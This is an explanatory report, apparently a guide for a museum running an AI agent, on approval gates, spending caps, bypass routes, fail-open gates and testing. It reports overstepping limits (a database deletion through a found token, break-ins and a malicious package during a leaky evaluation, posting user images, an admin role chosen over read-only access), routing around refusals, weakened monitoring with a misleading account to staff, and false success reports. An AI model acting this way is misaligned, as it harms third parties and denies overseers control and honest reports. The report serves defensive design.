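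The March figures describe an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's current documentation names Sonnet 5 as the default. In August, Anthropic reported further tests, but no new rate for the kind of overreach in the 52 cases. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of these attacks at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had not received, so it did not come only from tuning the classifier to known examples. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate for ordinary use.

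A second test, by Trajectory Labs, used prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the same models with no gate, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance and provides little evidence about the gate.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this comparison used real projects. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

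Auto mode looks less reliable on other workloads. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate, which they attribute to the different workload. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, auto mode also missed most of the harm hidden inside tools, although the classifier was a different model.

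In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Gates of this kind will therefore approve or block actions for people unfamiliar with shell commands. The published figures are all for Claude Code, and none measures unwanted posts, messages or purchases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A post on the museum's page matters less but is just as hard to take back, so announcements and advertisements should probably require a curator's approval, even if a model decides on everything else.

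### A request that a curator can judge

On the evidence so far, it isn't enough to put a person in front of a prompt. A raw request might show the curator the name boost_post, post number 48213, an audience code and the figure 2000, which could be euros or cents. Few people would do better with this than the testers did with shell commands. The harness could present the announcement and its advertisement like this:

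| Part of the request | What the curator reads |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Announce that we are open late on Friday and spend 20 euros on it." |
| Exact post | "We are open until 9 pm this Thursday." |
| Account | The museum's public page |
| Audience | All followers and anyone who visits the page; the advertisement goes to adults within 20 km |
| Cost | 20 euros in total, ending on Friday at 6 pm |
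| If it goes wrong | Staff can delete the post, but not what people have read; unspent money comes back |

The approver can easily see the wrong day when the instruction is directly above the post. The harness should copy the post, account, audience and cost from the held calls, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. The classifier ignores the agent's explanations for a similar reason. For shell commands, Caper reports the observed effects, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

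The line about what staff can undo follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues. Their participants considered the type of action, what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or a further confirmation for changes that are hard to undo. Curators would soon stop reading such a warning if every post carried one, so the museum should keep it for unusual cases, such as a new audience or a larger amount than before.

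Few requests should reach the curator. If a narrow grant covers the fifty routine replies a week, only the announcement needs the curator's decision. Yan's second group shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, but his sessions were too short to show what happens after weeks of answering them. The drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study suggests that the number of prompts matters over longer periods.

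Asking the curator to approve a whole plan also helps. A curator who reads the announcement, advertisement and follow-up messages together can notice that the advertisement starts before the post has the right picture, or that three messages go to the same person. The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands. But approving a plan in Claude Code only changes the agent's mode and doesn't limit it to the steps in the plan. The museum's harness should permit only the writes in the approved plan and ask the curator before the agent does anything else.

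The curator also needs more than one way to refuse. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. "No" could have meant "not with this command" or "don't do this at all", and the prompt didn't let the interviewee specify which. At the museum, one button could send the text back for correction and another could rule out any post on the subject. If the curator presses the second, the gate should block the agent's attempts to post on that subject through every tool the gate covers, including the browser.

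Some systems learn from past decisions and stop asking about requests the user has often approved. A curator who has clicked "allow" thirty times may trust the agent, or may have stopped reading the requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. If the museum wants replies to go out without review, a member of staff should make that decision deliberately and write the permission grant.

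## How is an agent's spending kept within a limit?

A curator who approves a 20-euro advertisement is approving only that payment. The museum also has to control the total, because an agent can spend a large sum in amounts too small for anyone to question. Running the agent's language model also costs money, even when the agent buys nothing.

| What the money goes on | When the amount becomes known |
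|---|---|
| Purchases, such as a picture frame | At the checkout, before payment |
| Advertising through boost_post | In advance as a maximum, which the platform uses up while the advertisement runs |
| Rented servers and storage | Later, because charges continue until someone shuts them down |
| Paid requests to other services | Usually before the call, from a price list |
| The agent's own model use | After the call, because the price depends on the length of the output |

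A gate can compare a charge with a limit only if it knows the amount, or at least a maximum, before the call.

### Small payments that add up

Suppose the museum's gate allows any boost_post call of up to 20 euros. An agent promoting an opening can still spend 600 euros by boosting thirty posts, because the gate checks each call correctly but doesn't track the total. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, describes the same weakness in payment rules, where a series of valid transactions can exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. An attacker might do this deliberately, but an agent that keeps retrying a failed task can do it too.

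The agent also needs a limit on its total spending. *Provable Compliance* (2026), which proposes a protocol, gives the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per payment on cloud services and $25,000 a month. After five payments of $5,000, the agent can't spend any more that month. The total limit has to cover all suppliers together. If each supplier had its own budget of $1,000, adding a supplier would let the agent spend another $1,000 without anyone raising a limit.

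A rate limit restricts the number of calls in a given period. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial company that kept trying to repair a corrupted entry and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. No attacker was involved. Churchill took the case from press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, so the details are second-hand.

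At those figures, each call cost about $3.30, so a limit of 100 calls an hour would have held the first hour's bill to about $330. Over an unattended weekend, the same limit would still allow 4,800 calls, costing about $16,000. A rate limit gives staff time to notice a problem, but if nobody notices, only a limit on the total stops the spending.

### Alerts and hard caps

A "budget" in a billing system can be either an alert or a hard cap. An alert notifies the owner that spending has passed a threshold but lets charges continue, while a hard cap blocks further charges. If the museum's agent starts overspending on Saturday night and the budget is only an alert, the charges may continue until someone reads it on Monday.

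Google Cloud's budgets used to send only alerts. Google opened a public preview of spend caps in July 2026, according to 武井's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a guide from a Japanese Google Cloud partner. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* now lists "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement" as separate options. With enforcement, Google sends warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the budget. Once estimated costs exceed 100 percent, it pauses new use of the service until the next month or until someone lifts the cap.

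Spending can exceed this cap because Google's cost estimates lag behind actual use and requests already under way run to completion. The customer pays for any excess, so Google advises setting the cap slightly below the real limit. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify: the Gemini API, Google's agent platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. If someone lifts a cap, it doesn't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so the agent's credential should not include permission to change billing settings.

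The cap also doesn't stop charges for servers and storage that are already running, which can be the expensive part. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that in May 2026 an agent assigned to scan a hobbyist network started five large servers on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894. According to Cross, the agent had no cost ceiling and needed no approval. A cap that blocked only new requests would have left the servers running, so the owner also needed a limit on their number and size, and an automatic shutdown.

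Other providers offer a similar mixture. For Microsoft's Azure, *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) recommends budget alerts and a limit on tokens, the pieces of text by which providers measure model use. A gateway enforces this limit before a request reaches the model. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists a control for Amazon's model service Bedrock that withdraws access when spending reaches a threshold but can't give each agent in a session its own budget. Model providers such as OpenAI also let a program cap the length of each output, which limits the cost of one call but not the number of calls.

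A prepaid balance is a hard cap on spending as long as it doesn't refill automatically. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, citing an interview with Fortune, reports that Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 in one weekend on programming with Anthropic's Claude. Whenever his balance ran low, his account bought another $1,000 of credit without requiring approval, and there was no maximum on these refills. Many of his employees had spending limits and needed permission to exceed them, but he had no limit.

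### Five purchases from one balance

A hard cap can fail when several agents share it. Suppose an owner has $100 left and five parallel runs of an agent are looking for the same $80 item. Each run reads the $100 balance and treats the purchase as within the limit. If all five pay before any of them records its payment, they spend $400. The budget condition for a grant, given earlier, can fail in the same way if the gate checks several calls before it updates the amount spent.

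To prevent this, the gate has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, during which no other run can read or change the balance. Let $B$ be the budget, $s$ the amount already spent, $r$ the amount reserved and $m$ the most the new call can cost. The gate allows the call only if

$$s+r+m\le B$$

and in the same step it raises $r$ by $m$. The first run reserves $80, since $0+0+80\le 100$. For the second, the sum is $0+80+80=160$, so the gate refuses it, and the other three as well.

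When the payment completes, the gate subtracts the reservation from $r$ and adds the actual price to $s$. If the shop charged only $72, the remaining $8 becomes available again and the owner has $28 left. If the shop rejected the order, the whole $80 becomes available to other runs.

Khan tested this race with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, where each model call used 23. In all 30 trials without a lock to keep the checks apart, all three calls went ahead and used a total of 69 units. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, only one agent proceeded, and spending stayed within the budget every time. Khan built the race deliberately and used settings that made the trials nearly identical, so they show how the overspending happens but not how often.

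The problem also occurs outside experiments. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of overspending from 21 open-source projects, along with 47 related entries such as requests for missing budget features. Of the 110 entries, 27 involved retry loops and 11 involved work passed to several agents, which can create this kind of race. He searched specifically for such reports, so the collection can't show what share of agents overspend.

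Checking the cost after each call is also too late to stop that call from exceeding the limit. Khan ran an agent stuck in a retry loop under five existing controls. Three counted steps instead of money, and the other two added up the cost only after a call had returned. Under all five, the agent exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 trials. Going over by one call may not matter when calls cost a fraction of a cent, but a check made after an $80 purchase can only report that the money has been spent.

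### How much to reserve

The gate can reserve the checkout price for a purchase, but for a model call it has to reserve a maximum, because the length of the output is still unknown. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. In a test with a budget of five cents, it served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending just over four cents. More exact estimates reduced the excess, but the most exact method added about one to two seconds per call. The reservation can also be too small for models that produce hidden reasoning, because the provider charges for that reasoning but the cap on output length may not cover it.

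If a response is lost, the gate can't determine whether to return the reserved money. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, releases the full reservation only when it has confirmation that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. This may stop the agent too early, but returning money that the shop has taken would let the agent spend it twice. An idempotency key can make a retry safe, but the reservation still has to stay in place until the result is known.

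An agent may be able to exceed its spending limit if the payment system counts only completed payments. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, calculates the day's spending from payments that have settled. If two payments could be checked before either settled, both could pass even if their total exceeded the limit.

The owner can divide the balance among runs instead of having them share it. Five runs with $20 each can't spend more than $100 in total, but none of them can buy an $80 item. In Khan's experiment, splitting 60 units three ways blocked every call, while splitting 100 units let all three proceed.

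Splitting a budget between agents must not increase the total they can spend. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents that work together, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from the budget of the agent that delegates the work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent that handed over minus $50 would have ended up with $50 more. The next version fixed this by requiring all amounts to be zero or more.

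A signed budget limits total spending only if something also tracks what the agent has spent. With the *AIP* (2026) protocol for delegating work, one agent can give another a signed credential with a budget of 50 cents. The program that verifies the credential leaves tracking the total to the harness. If the harness doesn't do this, the agent can make repeated 50-cent payments with the same credential.

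### Limits that the agent can't change

The right spending limit can be zero when a user asks an agent only to find a product. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites in a browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He gave it his address and access to his grocery delivery accounts. Operator ordered the eggs for $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database.

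OpenAI's *Operator System Card* had promised confirmation prompts before critical actions. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally didn't send confirmations. Almost any monthly cap would have allowed the purchase because it was so small. The task asked only for a comparison, so it needed a spending limit of zero, enforced outside the agent. A delivery account without a saved payment card would have provided that limit.

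Many payment companies issue a test-mode key for trial runs. The company's system responds to requests made with this key, but no money moves. This is more realistic than a stub the museum writes, because the responses come from the payment company. The test key prevents spending only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a live key in a file it can read or a browser logged in to a shop with a saved card.

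For real purchases, the owner can use a single-use card or a card with a spending cap. The card issuer refuses payments beyond the limit whether the agent pays through a tool, a script or the browser. Neither card prevents the agent from ordering the wrong thing. A card cap also gives little protection with services that bill after use. If an agent runs up $6,531 in server charges and the card has a $100 limit, the payment fails but the owner still owes the money. For these services, the cap has to apply to usage.

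### Signed purchase mandates

The issuer of a card with a spending limit knows how much the agent may spend, but not what the owner wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, adds this information in signed documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate authorises the contents of the order and a payment mandate authorises the payment. The seller verifies the checkout mandate, and the company that supplies the payment credential verifies the payment mandate.

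If the museum's agent buys a picture frame while a curator is present, the agent assembles the order and the shop signs it. The curator then reads the final order on a trusted screen, which must not use a language model, and signs the mandates, which contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's order. If the agent later swaps the frame for a more expensive one, the fingerprint no longer matches and verification fails.

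When the curator isn't there, the agent can work from an open mandate, which the curator signs in advance and which sets limits instead of specifying a finished order. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists limits on the amount, the payee, the means of payment, the date, the number of uses and the total. The curator might allow one payment of up to 60 euros to either of two shops by Friday. Once the agent has chosen a frame, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key, and the companies verify that the purchase is within the limits. They must use ordinary program code for this check, so persuasive text in the shop's product description can't influence it.

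To enforce a limit on total spending, the verifier has to keep a running total of payments under each mandate and check that adding the new payment wouldn't exceed the limit. Checking the signature isn't enough, because the signed mandate stays the same however often the agent uses it. If payments can arrive in parallel, the verifier also has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Farigate, a commercial gate that supports AP2, records limits on totals and repeated use but doesn't enforce them yet.

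AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, to prevent it from approving several orders with the same mandate. But this relies on the agent to follow the rule, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions may break it. To enforce the rule, a verifier would have to remember which mandates the agent has already used.

A spending limit also needs a clear unit. AP2's documentation defines payment amounts in cents, but its example of a total limit is 1000.00, with no unit beyond the currency. A program that read a limit in cents as dollars would allow spending of 100 times the intended amount.

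AP2 is still at an early stage. In April 2026, FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in, announced that it would work on specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the work as ongoing. In July, Lumar's *AP2* classed adoption as early pilots, with named users but no independent measurements. Until the museum's suppliers accept mandates, a single-use card with a 60-euro limit is more practical for buying the frame, and a curator should check the order before the agent pays.

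## How do unintended writes still get through, and how can a gate be tested?

The museum's spending limits and approval screen depend on its gate, so they don't help if a write takes a route without one, if something alters the call after the check, or if the gate crashes and lets everything through. Writes can also cause harm when staff mistake a live system for a closed test, or when calls that are harmless individually cause harm together. Reports from 2026 describe each of these problems in systems built by experienced engineers.

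### A write that takes another route

Agents often try another route when the intended one fails. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. A gate that covered only the drive would have missed it. The classifier now also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another.

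In April 2026 an agent reached a live system by a second route. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using a programming agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which erased the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

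The hosting company, Railway, did have a safeguard against such mistakes. Its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that anyone who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent had found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion straight to the API, where it took effect immediately. The token covered the whole account, far more than the task needed. The API also removed the backups from view, so they seemed to have disappeared. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described 30 hours of disruption. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting him.

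Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API too. This is a good fix because the delay now applies whichever route the agent takes. Crane suggested requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message. An agent could easily type the name, so the text message is better, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages.

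Railway also recommends that agents use its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. The server can't restrict an agent that finds an old token and calls the API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. An owner who switches to the server should also cancel the old tokens.

To test for second routes, the museum can try to publish a harmless marker by every route available to the agent. The marker could be a different made-up word for each route, sent to a page that only staff can open. While the agent has no permission to publish, none of the words should appear there. Staff should list the routes from the credentials on the agent's computer, including saved passwords and logged-in browsers, because a list of tools would leave out a forgotten key. Dhuri, for example, found that his own test program had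 left four AI companies' access keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, though no agent used another company's key.

### A call that changes after the check

A hook in the harness checks a call as the model wrote it. If the agent publishes through a script, the harness passes the command to a shell, the shell starts the script, and the script builds the request to the platform. Each program interprets the text it receives and may treat characters such as quotation marks and backslashes as special, so the command that runs can differ from the one the gate allowed.

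In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 47,828 shell commands from 261 working sessions by six developers at one company, all on Windows. Rerunning old commands could have done damage, so the researchers used a "witness", a stand-in that reports the text it receives and executes nothing. They then applied the receiving program's own rules for reading text to decide whether the command still meant the same thing.

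The only commands that changed were those with certain features, such as embedded code, backslash pairs, arguments containing quotation marks, or very long text. Of the 7,491 such commands that went through Claude Code's Bash tool, 902 (12.0 percent) changed. Across both agents and both shells in the study, 1,199 commands changed, about 2.5 percent of all those collected.

When the tool merged backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error message in 535 of 663 cases. When it cut a command short, the command failed visibly every time, but the error message made the agent's text look like the cause. Agents then often rewrote a command that had been correct.

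The 12 percent rate doesn't hold in every setup. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of the 657 commands that had these features were changed, and Claude Code's commands on Linux all arrived as written. The study also didn't measure whether altered commands got past a gate or did any harm. But a gate offers no protection if the command that runs deletes a different folder from the one the gate approved.

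In a separate experiment, thirteen models had to save a change to a program with a short message containing quotation marks, in a setup known to alter such text. All the models wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success although the run had failed. If the museum publishes an exhibition title through a script, the title could lose its quotation marks in the same way. Sending the text to publish_post as a structured value is safer because no shell has to interpret it, but the text may still be altered. On each operating system, one of the four MCP servers that took structured values changed some of the test texts.

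Intact, a repair by Yang and colleagues, passes the text through a channel that the program causing the problem doesn't interpret, such as a file, and refuses the call if no such channel exists. Adding more quotation marks usually moves the problem to the next program. Intact rescued 137 of 173 failed test tasks in which a call had changed, and in everyday use it added about 4 milliseconds per command. Showing the agent what had changed made no measurable difference, so the harness has to do the repair.

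The repair must not hide the call from the gate. If Intact replaced a command with an instruction to run a file, a hook that received only this instruction could not check the command. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the permission rules to the original call.

As a test, the museum can publish markers with quotation marks, backslashes, line breaks, accented letters and a few thousand characters, then compare the page with the approved text character by character. It should compare commands by what they do, because two differently written commands can do the same thing. The museum should repeat the test after every repair, since one fault can hide another. On a path with two faulty steps, 38 of 69 failures appeared only after the researchers repaired the first step.

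### A live environment taken for a closed one

Dry runs and tests are safe only if their writes can't reach the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that did not meet this condition. In each test, a Claude model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access. It could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

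In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's public software registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

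These six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. The small share is not very reassuring, because the earliest incident dates from April and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of them until July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Two of the three affected companies hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

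The false instruction also influenced how the models interpreted what they found. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Likewise, telling an agent in a dry run that the harness will record its posts without sending them helps only if that is true. If the stub doesn't cover one of the write tools, the agent has been told that a real post is harmless.

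Anthropic regards the incidents as more an operational failure than one of the models' values. That fairly describes how the models got onto the internet. It fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, since it recognised in all four runs that the system was real and kept going. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 should not have gone as far as it did, whatever it believed about its environment.

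OpenAI's research environment was also less closed than it should have been. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, but anyone who had a link could open it. The images came from users who had not opted out of letting their data be used for training. As of 25 September, OpenAI had arranged for the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still working on the rest.

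OpenAI had prepared the data before its agents received it. The company removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers, according to *OpenAI says its rogue agents posted 53 ChatGPT users’ images online* (Constantin, 2026). A photograph can still show a recognisable face, and OpenAI declined to say whether any of the posted images did. The agents posted the images before the company tightened its research environment in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*. OpenAI expects its review of past activity to take months, so it may find more cases.

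The fix is to block outgoing connections by default and open only those the test needs. Anthropic lists other checks that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including testing every path to the internet before the runs and watching the logs during them. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly listed the systems that belonged to the exercise. The museum should give its agent such a list in every dry run, in case the barrier fails.

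Before each dry run, a program with no language model can test whether the environment is closed by trying to contact the platform and a server that the museum controls. It should run on the agent's computer, under the agent's account and with the same settings. If the environment is closed, every attempt fails and the server's log stays empty. Asking the supplier isn't enough, since both parties can be mistaken, as Anthropic and Irregular were.

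### A gate that breaks down

If a gate crashes or can't reach the service that makes its decisions, the harness either lets the waiting call go ahead (the gate fails open) or blocks it (the gate fails closed). Owners may assume that their gate fails closed without having seen it fail.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional gate in Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. The gate uses a model to check whether a proposed call complies with a security policy, and the model should return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". But the program also allows the call if the model's output is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the six paths through this code allow the call.

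In this case, two later checks would have blocked the call if the gate had reported an error, but the gate turned every error into an ordinary "allow". The later checks therefore could not distinguish a call that the model had approved from one that nobody had checked. A gate should instead return "no decision" as a separate result, and every later check should treat it as a refusal.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of the prompts sent by programming agents, takes the opposite approach. It blocks a prompt if its classifier takes more than 10 seconds, returns something unreadable, gives an unknown answer or can't be reached. The reasoning is that a leak can't be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. The same reasoning applies to public posts.

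Some gates fail open on purpose. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates made of fixed rules. If a gate's own code throws an error, the harness records the error and lets the call through, so that bugs in the gate don't cause false blocks. This is reasonable for calls that only read data, such as opening hours, and perhaps for experiments with no real consequences.

Suppose the museum's agent makes ten posts a day, or 3,650 a year, and the gate is down 0.1 percent of the time. About four posts a year would go out unchecked if the gate fails open, or arrive late if it fails closed. Failing open could be worse than this estimate implies, because an agent that has received several refusals may still be trying when the gate goes down.

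Failing closed is risky when waiting does damage. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot control system that stops all actions by default if the controlling layer crashes, but warns that this could cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), another gate for robots, addresses this by approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. These actions have their own narrow policy, so the robot can still stop when no other action is allowed.

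The museum might need the same arrangement for advertising. If a running advertisement gives the wrong price and the gate is down, the agent should still be able to pause it and notify a curator, but not restart it or delete posts. The rule for these exceptions has to be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the policy service.

Staff can test the gate by disconnecting its policy service while a program submits a marker post. They should repeat the test with a service that responds too slowly, one that returns nonsense, and one that has no rule for publish_post. A missing rule needs its own test because Gemini CLI's gate checked a call against an empty policy when a tool had none. In every test, the marker should stay off the page and the log should record the reason. When the service comes back, the gate should recheck any waiting calls before releasing them.

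### Calls that are harmless one at a time

Suppose the museum's agent publishes a post on Monday about the engineers replacing the east wing alarm this week. On Tuesday it announces that the museum will close for two days. Each post is true and breaks no content rule, but together they reveal to a burglar when to break in. A gate that checks each post separately allows both.

Mythos 5's run contained a similar sequence. To publish its package, the model first had to open an email account and then an account with the package registry. A gate might have allowed each registration on its own, since people open such accounts every day. But the two together should have looked suspicious, because an exercise without internet access has no obvious need for a working email address. Cordon's whole-task check can catch such combinations if they occur within one task.

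A call can also be harmful because it allows harmful actions later. Anthropic reports that one of its agents had to set up read-only access to billing information and instead chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. Otherwise, whoever received the role could have used it for almost anything, and the platform would have accepted those actions as authorised. Changes to accounts, roles and spending limits therefore need separate approval, even if they don't publish or spend anything.

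Whether a command does harm also depends on the state of the system. A command that discards recent changes to a program destroys work only if the programmer has unsaved changes. Claude Code's classifier now receives information about unsaved work before it classifies such a command. The museum's gate could likewise check how many people have replied to a post before allowing the agent to delete it.

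To catch harmful combinations, a gate has to keep its record of the agent's actions for longer than a session. Otherwise, the alarm post and the closure post will both pass because the agent wrote them on different days. A longer record will also cause more false blocks, because each new post can conflict with more earlier ones and most of those conflicts will be harmless.

The museum can test the gate with short sequences in which each step is permitted but the whole breaks a written rule. It should submit each sequence once in a single session and once over several days. The gate should refuse no later than the step that would break the rule. These tests cover only the combinations that staff have thought of, so a curator should still occasionally read a week's posts together.

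### Carrying out the tests

Testers should first check that the environment is closed, because testing a gate means attempting a forbidden write, which will go through if the gate fails. The tests should therefore use the staff page, a key that can publish only there, and an advertising account with no money in it.

Next, an ordinary program should send the forbidden calls directly to the gate. Dhuri's experiment showed that agents attempt too few of these calls to test the gate thoroughly. Runs with an agent are still useful afterwards, because an agent may find a route that nobody listed.

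Every test also needs a counterpart in which the write should succeed. With a valid grant, the same marker should appear on the page exactly once, with the right text. Without this check, an expired key or a platform failure could keep every marker off the page and make a broken gate appear to work. Staff should also confirm from the logs that the gate was on or off as planned, to avoid an error like the one in Dhuri's script.

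### Comparing the gate's log with the platform's

The gate's log contains only the calls that reached the gate, so a write that bypasses the gate doesn't show up in it. To find such writes, the museum has to compare the log with the platform's own record of the account's activity.

| Gate's log | Platform's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The same text, once | The gate and the route worked |
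| Allowed | A different text | Something altered the call after the check |
| Allowed | Nothing | The call got lost, or the platform refused it |
| Refused | The text appears | The agent used another route, or the gate was in log-only mode |
| No entry | A new text appears | The write bypassed the gate, or a member of staff published it |

The comparison is easier if the agent has its own key, because staff posts then don't look like writes that bypassed the gate. The public page is a poor substitute for the platform's activity log because it doesn't show posts that the agent published and then deleted. If the platform has no activity log, a program can copy the page every few minutes, though it may miss a post that was online only briefly.

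Both logs are also needed to show which safeguard stopped a write. In some of Dhuri's runs without a gate, the mock service refused the forbidden request. If he had recorded only whether the forbidden action took place, those runs would have looked the same as runs in which the agent never tried it. Without both logs, the museum could credit its gate with refusals that came from the platform.

A program can make this comparison every night during normal operation. Regular checks matter because outsiders may not report a problem. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and the company says that reading network logs or transcripts more closely could have helped.

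### Why the agent's own report doesn't count

An agent's closing report may be wrong even if the agent hasn't tried to deceive anyone. In Dhuri's study, Codex CLI worked on 36 programming steps with the rules file. In 11 of them, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests Dhuri used for scoring. The agent had passed the tests it wrote itself, so its statement about them was true. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed, often because they hadn't noticed that something had changed their command.

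Dhuri therefore based his verdicts on records that the agents couldn't change, including the gate's log, the service's log and the hidden tests. He treated everything the agents wrote as an unverified claim. In the first round of scoring, he didn't know which runs had used the rules file, so his expectations couldn't affect his judgement.

The museum should keep both logs on a computer the agent can't access. Even an agent that is only tidying up could damage a log in its workspace. According to the-geek.ru's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring twice in October 2026, and one of them told staff the opposite.

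### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the museum runs 300 independent trials of its gate without a failure. As with clean dry runs, the 95 percent limit on the failure rate $p$ is the rate at which a clean series has a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The museum can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. When no trial fails, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

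The practical effect of a 1 percent rate depends on how often the agent attempts a forbidden write. At a hypothetical 50 attempts a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 percent. The museum might accept that risk if each write could cost it 20 euros, but probably not if each could publish the membership list.

Small tests provide very little evidence. Even if none of Dhuri's 15 runs per condition had crossed a boundary, the true rate of crossings could have been as high as 18 percent.

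The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending the same forbidden post 300 times to a gate made of fixed rules amounts to one trial, because the gate returns the same result every time. Testing each rule, route and type of failure a few times is better for such a gate. A gate that relies on a language model needs many more trials with different wordings, because a small change in the text can change the result.

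The 1 percent applies only to the kinds of calls and routes tested. A clean series through publish_post provides no information about the browser. The figure also applies only to the gate as it was during the test, so the count starts again when the museum repairs a fault, replaces the model or connects a new tool.
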